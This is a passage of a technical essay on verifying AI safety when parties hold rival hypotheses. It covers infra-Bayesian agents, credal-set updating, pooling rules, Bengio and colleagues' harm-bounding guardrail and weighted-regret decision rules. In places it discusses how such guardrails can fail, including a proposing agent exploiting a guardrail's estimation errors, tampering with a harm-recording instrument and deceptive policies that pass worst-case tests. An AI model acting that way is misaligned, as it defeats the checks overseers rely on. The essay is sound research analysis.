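Always pulling the first arm has an infra-regret of 0.1 per pull, and always pulling the second has none. If the law is true, the agent's expected reward is at least the best guaranteed value minus its infra-regret. Infra-regret is a less demanding standard than ordinary regret, which compares the policy with the best one for the actual environment. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, an agent that always pulls the second arm has an ordinary regret of 0.3 per pull but an infra-regret of zero.

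An agent rarely knows in advance which law holds, so it has to learn. A class of laws is learnable if there are policies whose infra-regret tends to zero under every law in the class as the agent gives more weight to the distant future, which makes losses from early experiments matter less. *Performance guarantees* proves this for laws that limit the odds of each action's outcomes separately and in the same way every turn. The agent takes the action with the lowest average loss so far, but tries the others less and less often. Murphy can vary the odds to mislead it, but only within the law's limits. If the law caps an action's expected loss at 0.3, that action's average loss cannot stay well above 0.3, so the agent can always switch to an action at least that good. Kosoy proved a similar result for laws with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can always get from any state to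 any other.

That condition excludes traps, which are irreversible bad outcomes that an agent cannot learn about without causing them. Suppose turning left first leads to a permanently bad outcome under one law, and turning right first does so under another. No policy has low infra-regret under both laws. Ordinary Bayesian learners have the same problem, and infra-Bayesianism was not designed to solve it.

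Partial hypotheses could also make a large world model easier to build. Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how a modeller can group detailed states into coarser ones and use credal sets for the transitions between them. An agent can plan with the coarse model, ignoring the detailed dynamics, and still have performance guarantees for the detailed model. In a merged model, an expert on one part of a power grid could contribute a hypothesis about that part without inventing probabilities for everything else.

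Such guarantees require laws that capture enough of what happens. A variant of an example in *Performance guarantees* shows how approximate a useful law can be. Suppose each observation of 1 adds 1 to the agent's loss, and one of its two actions, the penalized one, adds another 1. The world produces a 1 at every square-free position, meaning a position not divisible by any square above 1, and a 0 elsewhere. An agent might have the habit of taking the penalized action whenever it sees this sequence. Now add a law that requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the others open. Always taking the unpenalized action limits the average loss under this law to about 0.67. Murphy could exploit the habit by producing the square-free sequence, which gives an average loss of about 0.61 from observations and another 1 from the action. The habit therefore has an infra-regret of at least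 0.94 per turn, so an agent with low infra-regret under this law cannot have it, even though the law describes the sequence only roughly.

The post also describes a case that the theory handles badly. An agent has learned only that hot stoves burn, so it expects the worst from everything else. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. Murphy would not have allowed this much good luck just to trick the agent into touching the stove, so low infra-regret hardly constrains what the agent does next, and it might touch the stove. A law that limited the average harm from unmodelled events might help, but the post finds no satisfactory period over which to average. A fixed period fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer, and the definition of learnability does not allow a period tied to the agent's own horizon. The post concludes that the general guarantees provable in 2023 were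 "pretty weak", though better than those of classical theory.

### Why the update remembers other histories

Appel and Kosoy use a coin-toss game to show that updating each distribution in a credal set separately can make an agent abandon a plan that was best by its own standard. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the Copy environment, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the Reverse Heads environment, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

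If the coin lands tails, saying "tails" helps in Copy and does no harm in Reverse Heads. An agent that doesn't randomise therefore has two plans worth comparing.

| Plan | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent should plan to say "tails" every time. If the coin lands heads, updating each environment separately leaves both in the set, because heads was equally likely in both. Either answer then earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to keep to its plan.

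The missing information is what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Weighted by the 50% chance of tails, those earnings are 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Adding them makes saying "tails" worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, and saying "heads" worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The worst cases are again 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent keeps to its plan of saying "tails".

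Infra-Bayesian agents keep this information by attaching an offset to each distribution. Each member of the set becomes a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is the offset. If f gives the reward for each history, the pair's value is λE_μ[f] + b. Let L equal 1 on histories that fit a new observation and 0 on all others, and let g be the reward the agent would have received on those other histories. The update is

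(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]).

The first part removes the histories that did not happen, and the second adds their expected reward to the offset. A final step shifts and rescales all the pairs so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. This leaves the ranking of options unchanged. With a single distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option and doesn't change their ranking, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. With several distributions, the offsets can differ and so affect which distribution is the worst case.

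A verifier that approves a complete policy in advance doesn't need this rule, because it adds up the probability of harm over all histories. The rule matters if the AI system replans later. Suppose a policy must keep the total probability of harm below 1%, and a fair coin is flipped. The policy's actions after tails add 0.8 percentage points to that total under A's hypothesis and nothing under B's. After heads, the system can choose between two options.

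| Option after heads | Total harm under A | Total harm under B | Highest risk after seeing heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8% + 0.1% = 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Y | 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The complete policy stays within the 1% ceiling with X and exceeds it with Y. A system that updated each hypothesis separately after seeing heads and then applied the ceiling again would reject X and accept Y. The parties approved a limit on the whole policy, and a system that ignores what could have happened after tails can exceed that limit. Some people would still defend choosing Y, since the danger that would have followed tails can no longer occur.

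### A union and a prior over sets

Infra-Bayesians can combine several credal sets in two ways, and rival parties need to know which one they are agreeing to. The first is the union discussed so far, which Aryal and colleagues call a Knightian mixture. The second is an infra-Bayesian prior, which gives each set a weight and adds up the weighted worst cases:

V(π) = w_A V(π, Λ_A) + w_B V(π, Λ_B).

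Inside each party's set the agent still assumes the worst, but between the parties it averages.

Suppose action a is worth at least 10 under A's set but may be worth as little as 0 under B's, and action b is worth at least 4 under both.

| Action | Worst case under A | Worst case under B | Union | Equal prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent chooses b if it uses the union and a if it uses the equal prior. With a prior, it chooses a whenever A's weight is above 40%, even though a could be worth nothing under B. A fully infra-Bayesian agent can therefore still choose an action that is disastrous according to one party's hypothesis.

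If each set contains only one distribution, an infra-Bayesian prior is ordinary pooling. With equal weights, the parties would approve the fast policy from the earlier example, which breaks the ceiling under B's hypothesis, and they would again be arguing over weights.

A prior does give each party some protection when the agent can learn from its mistakes. If the weighted average of a policy's infra-regrets is r, its infra-regret under a law with weight w is at most r/w. In the example, action a has an infra-regret of 0 under A and 4 under B. The average is 2, and dividing it by B's weight of 1/2 gives a bound of 4. In a learnable class, the best policy for a prior that gives every law some weight has an average infra-regret that tends to zero, so its infra-regret under each law also tends to zero. An agent that can repeat the choice will try a, notice if it keeps earning nothing, and change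 to b. This may take a long time if the party harmed by a has a small weight, and it doesn't protect that party if the first attempt causes permanent harm.

Each observation changes the weights in a prior, much as in Bayes' rule, whereas a union has no weights to change. When the agent has nothing to gain or lose on other histories, it multiplies each set's weight by the lowest probability that any member of the set gave to the observation. If A's set gave it between 20% and 60% and B's gave it exactly 40%, equal weights become 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. A party therefore loses influence by giving a wide range, even if the true probability is at the high end.

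The two combinations also treat hopeless hypotheses differently. Suppose B's set gives every action a worst case of 0. In a prior, B then adds the same amount to every action's value, so the agent follows A. In a union of A's and B's sets, every action that A values at 0 or more has a worst case of 0, and maximin can't choose between them.

Parties can also choose something in between by agreeing on a range of weights. If A's weight is between 30% and 70%, action a is worth at least 3 and the agent picks b. If the range is 45% to 55%, a is worth at least 4.5 and the agent picks a. The union corresponds to the full range from 0 to 100%, which is the only range that protects a party against every outcome its own hypothesis allows. Parties who want the guarantee from the worst-case test therefore have to ask for a union explicitly.

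### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

At a workshop of the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The program stores only the extreme points of each set, which are enough to find the worst case. It can also nest unions and priors inside each other.

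They first gave the agent a single distribution in four ordinary two-armed slot-machine problems, where its results exactly matched a Bayesian agent's. They also ran it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box based on its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent picked the best option at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

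In their test of Knightian uncertainty, the infra-Bayesian agent faced the machine whose first arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and whose second pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. It always pulled the second arm, so the most it could lose relative to the better arm was 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per pull. A Bayesian agent certain that the first arm was better could lose 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The paper therefore reports lower worst-case regret for the infra-Bayesian agent, but this result depends on which Bayesian agents it is compared with. Those in the test were each certain of one corner of the range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

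The most informative experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1, one with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used a union to combine the safe and risky hypotheses, and an ordinary prior over which arm was better. The Bayesian agents used priors for both questions. Some were greedy, always taking the action with the highest expected value, and others used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. Regret here is the difference between the agent's reward and what the best policy would get if the true world were known.

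| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
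| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. The worse arm gives 0.4 less reward per pull on average, so a regret of 39.6 means choosing it 99 times. The infra-Bayesian agent apparently learned which arm gave more reward and used that knowledge to avoid it.

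The regret figures imply that the dangerous arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull. Pulling it then loses 9.6 on average in a risky world, and avoiding it loses 0.4 in a safe one. Ignoring what the agent might learn, avoiding it is the better bet whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4%, so a Bayesian would need only a modest suspicion of danger to be as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The union helps people who cannot agree whether that probability is above 4%, or who don't trust their own estimate, but it gives them less reward if the world is safe.

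The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and finitely many outcomes, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It is also limited to stateless problems, where an action earns a reward but doesn't change the agent's next situation. Even after the loss of 1,000, the agent has the same two arms available on the next pull. Aryal and colleagues say that work on multi-step decisions is under way. A world model for a power grid or a biology laboratory would need to handle such decisions, because the most serious harms there remove later options.

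## The case for weighting rival hypotheses by evidence

Advocates of weighting object that the worst-case test lets a hypothesis block a policy even after years of bad predictions. Their proposals range from plain averaging to rules that keep a worst-case test but apply it only to hypotheses that fit the data reasonably well.

### What pooling does to a minority view

Linear pooling gives an event the weighted average of the parties' probabilities:

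P(event) = w_A P_A(event) + w_B P_B(event),

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. When data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each party's weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to those data, and then rescales the weights so that they still add up to 1. A party whose hypothesis predicts well therefore gains weight.

Geometric pooling multiplies probabilities instead. Each outcome x gets a probability proportional to

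P_A(x)^w_A × P_B(x)^w_B.

Linear and geometric pooling treat a minority that assigns a high probability to harm very differently. Suppose ten parties have equal weights, nine of them put the probability of harm at 0.1%, and the tenth puts it at 50%. With a 1% ceiling, the policy fails under linear pooling, which gives about 5.1%, but passes under geometric pooling, which gives about 0.2%. If one party gives harm a probability of zero, the geometric pool is also zero, however high the others' estimates are.

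Geometric pooling can give a lower probability of harm than any party does. Suppose A assigns 0.9% to a leak and 0.1% to a fire, B assigns the reverse, and both rule out having a leak and a fire together. Each party then puts the total probability of harm at 1%, but geometric pooling with equal weights over the three outcomes (leak, fire and neither) gives about 0.6%. The rule's one advantage is that the parties get the same answer whether they update before or after pooling, provided they agree on how probable the new evidence is under each outcome. For a safety test, that doesn't seem to justify understating the danger.

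Linear pooling gives each party a guarantee that depends on its weight. Suppose the weighted average of harm is at most ε. No term in the average is negative, so party i's own term cannot exceed the total:

w_i P_i(harm) ≤ w_1 P_1(harm) + … + w_n P_n(harm) ≤ ε.

Dividing by w_i gives P_i(harm) ≤ ε/w_i. If A and B have equal weights, a 1% ceiling on the average only guarantees that the probability of harm is at most 2% under each. This bound can't be tightened, because a policy with zero probability of harm under A and a 2% probability under B still passes. With ten equally weighted hypotheses, the bound is 10%.

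A and B could restore the 1% limit for each of them by lowering the ceiling on the average to 0.5%. But they would then reject a policy that both think has a 0.8% probability of harm, even though it would pass the worst-case test.

Evidence makes the guarantees unequal. If the data are ten times as probable under A's hypothesis as under B's, weights that started equal become 10/11 for A and 1/11 for B. A's guarantee improves to 1.1% and B's worsens to 11%. This is fair if A's hypothesis is right, but dangerous if B's is right and the data were a fluke.

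### A cautious but plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a rule that uses evidence without averaging away a correct minority view. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. An equal vote works only if most members agree with that person about the harm. Relying on whichever member predicts the most harm always gives a safe upper bound. Real theories are not equally credible, so Bengio and colleagues take account of each one's posterior, its probability given the data.

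Their guardrail checks actions while the AI system is running. It calculates an upper estimate of the harm from a proposed action and rejects the action if the estimate is above a ceiling. In the simplest version, it finds the hypothesis with the largest value of

posterior of h × P_h(harm),

and uses that hypothesis's own probability of harm as the estimate. An invented example with three hypotheses shows how this works.

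| Hypothesis | Posterior | Harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Worrying | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Dire | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

The worrying hypothesis has the largest product, so the guardrail estimates the probability of harm at 20%. The average is about 3.2% and the worst case is 90%. With a 5% ceiling, a guardrail based on the average would allow the action, while this one would reject it.

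Bengio and colleagues first prove a guarantee for i.i.d. data, meaning observations drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. They assume a finite or countably infinite list of distinct hypotheses that includes the true one and gives it a prior probability above zero. The posterior of the true hypothesis then tends to 1, so after some number of observations N it stays higher than the posterior of any other hypothesis. From then on, the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. This holds because any other hypothesis the guardrail picks has a smaller posterior but an equal or larger product of posterior and predicted probability of harm, so it must predict a higher probability of harm.

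Nobody can tell from the theorem when N has passed, and before then the estimate may be too low. In the example, it is high enough if the worrying hypothesis is true, but too low if the dire one is.

### When the data are not independent

An AI system's data are rarely i.i.d., because its observations depend on its past actions and the world changes around it. The true hypothesis may then lose weight by chance and never regain it. Suppose the true hypothesis gives a particular first observation a probability of 5%, a rival gives it 100%, and the two make identical predictions from then on. If that observation occurs, the true hypothesis loses most of its weight, and no later evidence restores it.

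Bengio and colleagues show that such losses have a limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 20%, for example, the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 1%. They compare the inverse of the posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever multiplying by 20, someone could expect to profit by buying the stock and selling it when it reached that point.

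Combining this limit with the ε/w argument gives a bound on the true probability of harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is never more than

the largest value of (posterior of h × P_h(harm)) / (δ × prior of the true hypothesis).

This bound is often useless. If the three hypotheses in the table started with equal priors and δ is 5%, it comes to 108%.

The guardrail can get a better bound by applying the worst-case test only to a plausible set of hypotheses. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis always stays in the set, so the highest harm in the set is a valid bound. In the example, α has to be below about 1.67%. Setting it at 1.5% removes the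 dire hypothesis, which has 1% of the total posterior, and keeps the worrying one, which has about 9% of the combined posterior of the first two. The bound is then 20%.

This offers rival parties a compromise between a permanent veto and an average. Each party knows that if its hypothesis is true, the guardrail will probably never drop it. But α depends on the prior of the true hypothesis, which nobody knows, so the parties have to use the smallest prior on the list to protect everyone. With three equal parties and δ at 5%, the limit on α is the 1.67% above. With a thousand equal parties, α has to be below 0.005%, and the guardrail can drop only hypotheses that the data have almost ruled out.

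The guarantee also fails if the true hypothesis is not among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when one hypothesis is that it favours heads and the only other is that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in each of the two hypotheses.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each of ten features is either present or absent in an arm, and the arm's average reward is the number of present features that count. The agent can see the features but doesn't know which ones count, so it starts with 1,024 equally probable hypotheses. The machine explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous.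 The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls each.

A guardrail given the true hypothesis prevented almost all explosions when the ceiling on risk was low enough, but not when the ceiling allowed a 10% risk on each pull. If every pull carries that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is about 93%. Anyone who wants to limit the danger of a whole policy therefore can't just apply the same ceiling to each action.

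A guardrail that used the posterior average also prevented all explosions at low ceilings and allowed many at high ones. The results for the guardrail that used the plausible set depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward.

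Each hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theoretical guarantee with δ at 5% requires α below about 0.005%. If α is above about 0.1%, there is no guarantee. In the simulation, the plausible set overestimated harm much more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated that probability. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the plausible set to an average, unless one wants the formal guarantee enough to accept very little useful action.

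Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, since a simple hypothesis can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm. They suggest that a mentor could show the agent some harmless behaviour. Finding the plausible set is also much harder computationally than estimating the posterior. A learned estimate will contain errors, which the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit.

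### Models of only part of the world

The harm bounds assume that some hypothesis correctly describes everything the system observes, the assumption infra-Bayesians reject. Burgess and Cohen try to relax it in an undated poster, *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, by using models that can decline to make a prediction. A weather model, for example, makes predictions only when the next observation is about the weather. This would let people verify separate models and combine them later.

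In their poster, Burgess and Cohen report a proof that if the collection contains an accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate whenever that model is active. They also describe work to confirm that similar harm bounds hold and an unfinished attempt to prove that one of their inequalities tightens towards equality. Even if they succeed, a party with an accurate model of epidemics would get no assurance from that model about power failures.

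### Dropping hypotheses that fit the data badly

Parties who can't agree on prior weights could compare hypotheses only by how well they fit the data. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, developed such a rule for investors who do not trust any single forecast. In its simplest form, the rule keeps a hypothesis h if

P_h(data) ≥ α × the highest probability that any hypothesis gives the data,

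where α is a threshold above 0 and no greater than 1. At α = 1, only the best-fitting hypotheses survive. The investor repeats the comparison after every observation, so a discarded hypothesis can return if later data suit it better.

Suppose again that the data are ten times as probable under A's hypothesis as under B's. If α is 0.15, B's hypothesis drops out and the fast policy from the earlier example passes. If α is 0.05, it stays and the policy fails. B therefore goes from a full veto to no protection as soon as the evidence crosses the threshold.

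When each hypothesis is a single distribution, the parties can agree on α by deciding how often they would tolerate dropping a true hypothesis. If B's hypothesis is true, the probability that the data will ever become more than 1/α times as probable under A's is at most α. With α at 5%, a true hypothesis with one rival therefore has at least a 95% chance of never being dropped. With n hypotheses, the chance of ever dropping the true one is at most (n − 1)α.

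Some disagreements can't be settled this way because the thing in dispute keeps changing. Epstein and Schneider illustrate this with a series of urns, each containing five black or white balls. A single coin toss decides the colour of one ball, which is the same in every urn. A new administrator chooses the other four balls for each urn, and the only rule is that both colours must appear. Someone who draws one ball from each urn can gradually learn the colour of the constant ball, but can't learn what the next administrator will choose.

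More data can temporarily widen the range of reasonable opinions. After five draws, three of them black, an observer with α = 0.1 puts the probability that the constant ball is black between 0.4 and 0.8. With α = 0.001, the range widens between the fifth and twentieth draws, because a longer record allows more explanations of what past administrators did. Similarly, rival parties could use data to settle how lethal a virus is, but not what an adaptable attacker will do next.

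### Weighted regret

Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, call Epstein and Schneider's threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and propose weights that fall gradually. Each hypothesis h has a weight v_h between 0 and 1, and the largest weight is always 1. When data arrive, the new weight is

v_h × P_h(data) / (the largest value of v_k × P_k(data) for any hypothesis k).

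They use these weights in minimax weighted expected regret, the rule davidad favours, which judges each option by how far it falls short of the best one. It chooses the option a with the smallest value of

max over all h of v_h × E_h[regret of a].

In Halpern and Leung's example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs. One cupcake is broken if the stairs are ten feet high, and ten are broken if they are fifteen feet high. The customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for a new batch, or pay to check the box first. Both hypotheses start with a weight of 1. Then a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, which has a probability of 0.9 if one is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. The weight of the ten-cupcake hypothesis falls to about 0.39.

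| Option | Payoff, 1 broken | Payoff, 10 broken | Largest regret before report | Largest weighted regret after report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 3,855 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

The robot should check before the report and continue after it. Under maximin, it would go back to check in both cases. Even a report that the first 990 cupcakes were intact wouldn't change this, because the remaining ten could all be broken.

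Weighted regret is also less sensitive to the starting weights than expected utility is to the prior. An expected-utility maximiser would check if the priors were equal, but would continue if the probability of the lower stairs were 51% and go back if it were 49%. Under weighted regret, the agent would check unless one hypothesis had less than about half the weight of the other. The parties can also give every hypothesis a starting weight of 1, however many there are, and submitting the same hypothesis twice has no effect.

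However, regret depends on which options are available. Suppose the robot gets a fourth option that doubles the gains and losses of continuing. Before the passer-by's report, this option's largest regret is 20,000, so the robot wouldn't choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret of checking to 14,999 and leaves that of continuing at 10,000, so the robot now prefers to continue.

Halpern and Leung recommend their updating method only if the process generating the data is stable. In that case, the weights almost surely concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth, and the rule approaches ordinary expected-utility maximisation. A party whose hypothesis fits the data badly then has almost no influence on the decision.

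ARIA's first programme thesis, which Dalrymple wrote, cites the rule in its discussion of safety specifications. It gives an example specification that limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing. ARIA's second thesis, from May 2026, keeps the comparison with doing nothing.

The worst-case test could use the same weights by requiring v_h × P_h(harm) ≤ ε for every hypothesis. This is the ordinary test when all the weights are 1, and as evidence accumulates it limits the probability of harm, by each party's own estimate, to at most ε/v_h. The next table compares the options after data ten times as probable under A as under B, assuming the parties started with equal weights and agreed on a 1% ceiling. The last two columns give the highest probability of harm that an approved policy could have by each party's own estimate.

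| Test | What the parties must set | Fast policy | Limit for A | Limit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | No weights or threshold | Fails | 1% | 1% |
| Linear average | Prior weights | Passes | 1.1% | 11% |
| Plausible set, α = 2% | Prior weights and δ | Fails | 1% | 1% |
| Likelihood threshold of 0.05 | Threshold | Fails | 1% | 1% |
| Likelihood threshold of 0.15 | Threshold | Passes | 1% | None |
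| Weighted ceiling | Starting weights | Passes | 1% | 10% |

Whether the fast policy is adopted therefore depends on choices the parties make before they see any data, and each party has a reason to argue for the weights or threshold that suit it.

### Evidence about rare harm

More data would make these choices matter less if the data bore on the disagreement, but often they don't. Bengio and colleagues compare a hypothesis that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when an instrument records harm. The two make the same predictions while the instrument works, so ordinary experience leaves their relative weights where the parties first set them. If the instrument fails, the evidence will favour the wrong hypothesis. Until then, a plausible set with a small enough α would probably contain both, which could let an AI system avoid tampering with the instrument.

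Even when the data bear on the disagreement, collecting them can be dangerous. Suppose A and B differ only in how often the fast policy causes harm, which is 0.2% of runs under A and 1.5% under B. It takes about 176 harmless runs to favour A by ten to one. If B is right, the chance of at least one harmful run in those 176 is about 93%. Parties who can't accept that risk need other evidence, such as accidents in similar systems or trials in which they can contain the harm, and they have to agree in advance that it bears on their hypotheses.

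## The case that worst-case reasoning adds little

Both approaches, keeping all the hypotheses or weighting them by evidence, need at least one hypothesis that predicts harm reasonably well. Sceptics think finding such a hypothesis is nearly the whole problem, and that taking the worst case over a set adds little. Some philosophers also argue that a perfectly rational agent would never use sets of probabilities.

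### Telling harmful code from safe code

In a 2024 forum discussion of the framework proposed by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, one critic argued that most of the work lies in "getting something which is at all good at predicting the world". The critic's example was an AI system that writes software. Some programs exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who would have to fix them. If a conservative world model can't distinguish those programs from safe ones, it would have to block all code the system tries to run. The critic thought distinguishing them would probably take nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has.

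No method of combining hypotheses can separate harmful programs from safe ones if none of the hypotheses distinguishes between them. Suppose one in every 200 programs is harmful, and each hypothesis gives every program the same probability of harm. If these probabilities range from 0.5% to 3% across hypotheses, the worst-case test with a 1% ceiling rejects every program. Using only the 0.5% hypothesis approves every program, including the harmful ones.

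Someone defending the paper replied that the model has to predict only the variables that matter for the safety specification, and only for the outputs the AI system might produce. Cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the climate. A specification such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" might also need only a modest model.

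The critic doubted that this makes prediction easier, because almost anything in the world can affect the variables that matter, and pointed out that engineers can already check bridges with existing tools. A new world model would be useful if it let people check something they can't check now. The defender suggested a detailed model of the human body, which people could use to check whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Nobody has such a model, but the defender thought AI tools might help people build one fairly soon. It could then constrain an AI system that designs drugs, even if that system had a lot of information the model left out.

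The defender's other example was a chess program that must not lose within n moves. Human testers could play against it many times and still miss a winning line. Instead, someone could train a separate network to predict the rules of chess, estimate how often its predictions are wrong, and prove that the program can't lose within n moves under the rules it predicts. The rules are much easier to learn than good play, so the network can be far less capable than the program being checked. If one of the network's predictions fails during a game, the operators can shut the program down or switch it to a safe mode.

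These examples show that a world model need not always predict as well as the AI system it constrains, but they don't solve the zero-day problem. A proof that a program exploits no flaw needs an accurate account of the computer the program runs on, and that account probably omits any zero-day flaw. Developers could restrict the AI system to programs simple enough to verify, but they would lose some useful software. Shutting the system down after a failed prediction helps only if the prediction fails before the harm occurs.

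Worst-case reasoning does help in the chess example. The proof covers every legal move the opponent could make, so nobody has to predict the opponent. A proof based on a single probability distribution over those moves would show only how often the program would lose to an opponent whose moves follow that distribution. Worst-case reasoning is therefore useful when people understand how a system works but can't predict what someone will do to it. If parties A and B disagree about how an attacker will behave, a union of their hypotheses can cover both possibilities, but it won't reveal a zero-day that neither party can recognise.

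### Wide enough to expose harm, narrow enough to permit action

The commenter under davidad's post who hoped the set would expose any hidden trick gave a deliberately odd task as an example. An AI system must put two strawberries that are identical at the cellular but not the molecular level on a plate, and have no other large-scale effect. People would build a model with several levels, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates, and interpret it as a convex set of models. But a set wide enough to expose every harmful policy might also include the most damaging behaviour that randomly moving molecules could conceivably produce, in which case no policy would pass.

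Simply widening the set doesn't achieve the right balance. Suppose a reference model gives policy π a probability of harm q(π), and the set contains every distribution that differs from the reference by at most η on every event. The highest probability of harm is then q(π) + η, up to a limit of 100%, so the worst-case test becomes

q(π) ≤ ε − η.

This is an ordinary test of a single distribution against a lower ceiling. If the ceiling ε is 1% and η is 0.4%, the parties could get the same result by applying a 0.6% ceiling to the reference model alone. If η is above 1%, even doing nothing fails the test.

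This set does not help against deception either. If the reference model gives a deceptive policy a 0.1% probability of harm and an honest one 0.3%, no value of η rejects the deceptive policy and keeps the honest one. The margin has to depend on the policy. A margin of 40 percentage points for the deceptive policy and 0.2 for the honest one would work, but setting those margins requires already knowing which policy has less predictable effects, which is again a prediction problem.

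The critic in the 2024 discussion raised a related worry about Yoshua Bengio's Bayesian proposals, asking how anyone conservative over a million models could ever act. The defender answered that models can disagree about details and still agree on what matters. A building picked at random from anywhere on earth may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of having any particular floor plan, but it almost certainly has a door. This is a good answer if the models have weights. In an unweighted set, a single floor plan without a door reduces the lower probability of a door to zero, so the answer helps the worst-case test only if the parties have an admission rule that excludes such plans.

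Advocates can also choose tasks that limit what the AI system can affect. In another discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic predicted that a sufficiently conservative system would do nothing or lock the world into some least harmful path. A defender agreed that doing nothing was the most likely way for the approach to fail, but thought people could still specify some valuable tasks. For example, robots could install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, while speaking to people only from a highly structured script. Such limits leave fewer possible effects to predict. The defender acknowledged that these tasks might not be enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI.

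The commenter under davidad's post wanted a toy example in which every policy that passed the test clearly pursued its goal in some new, milder way. Nearly four years after the post, nobody appears to have published one. The slot-machine experiments by Aryal and colleagues come closest, since a union led their agent to avoid an arm that might be catastrophic. But they wrote the danger into one of the hypotheses, and a safe arm was always available. The experiments therefore didn't test whether a set can expose a harm that its builders had not described, or whether useful policies would still pass the test if it could. The lack of an example doesn't refute the idea, but a small one ought to be much easier to build than a model of the real world.

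### Blind spots that the parties share

A merged model includes only possibilities that at least one of its hypotheses includes. If every hypothesis gives an event zero probability, so does every mixture of those hypotheses, so making the set convex doesn't add the missing event.

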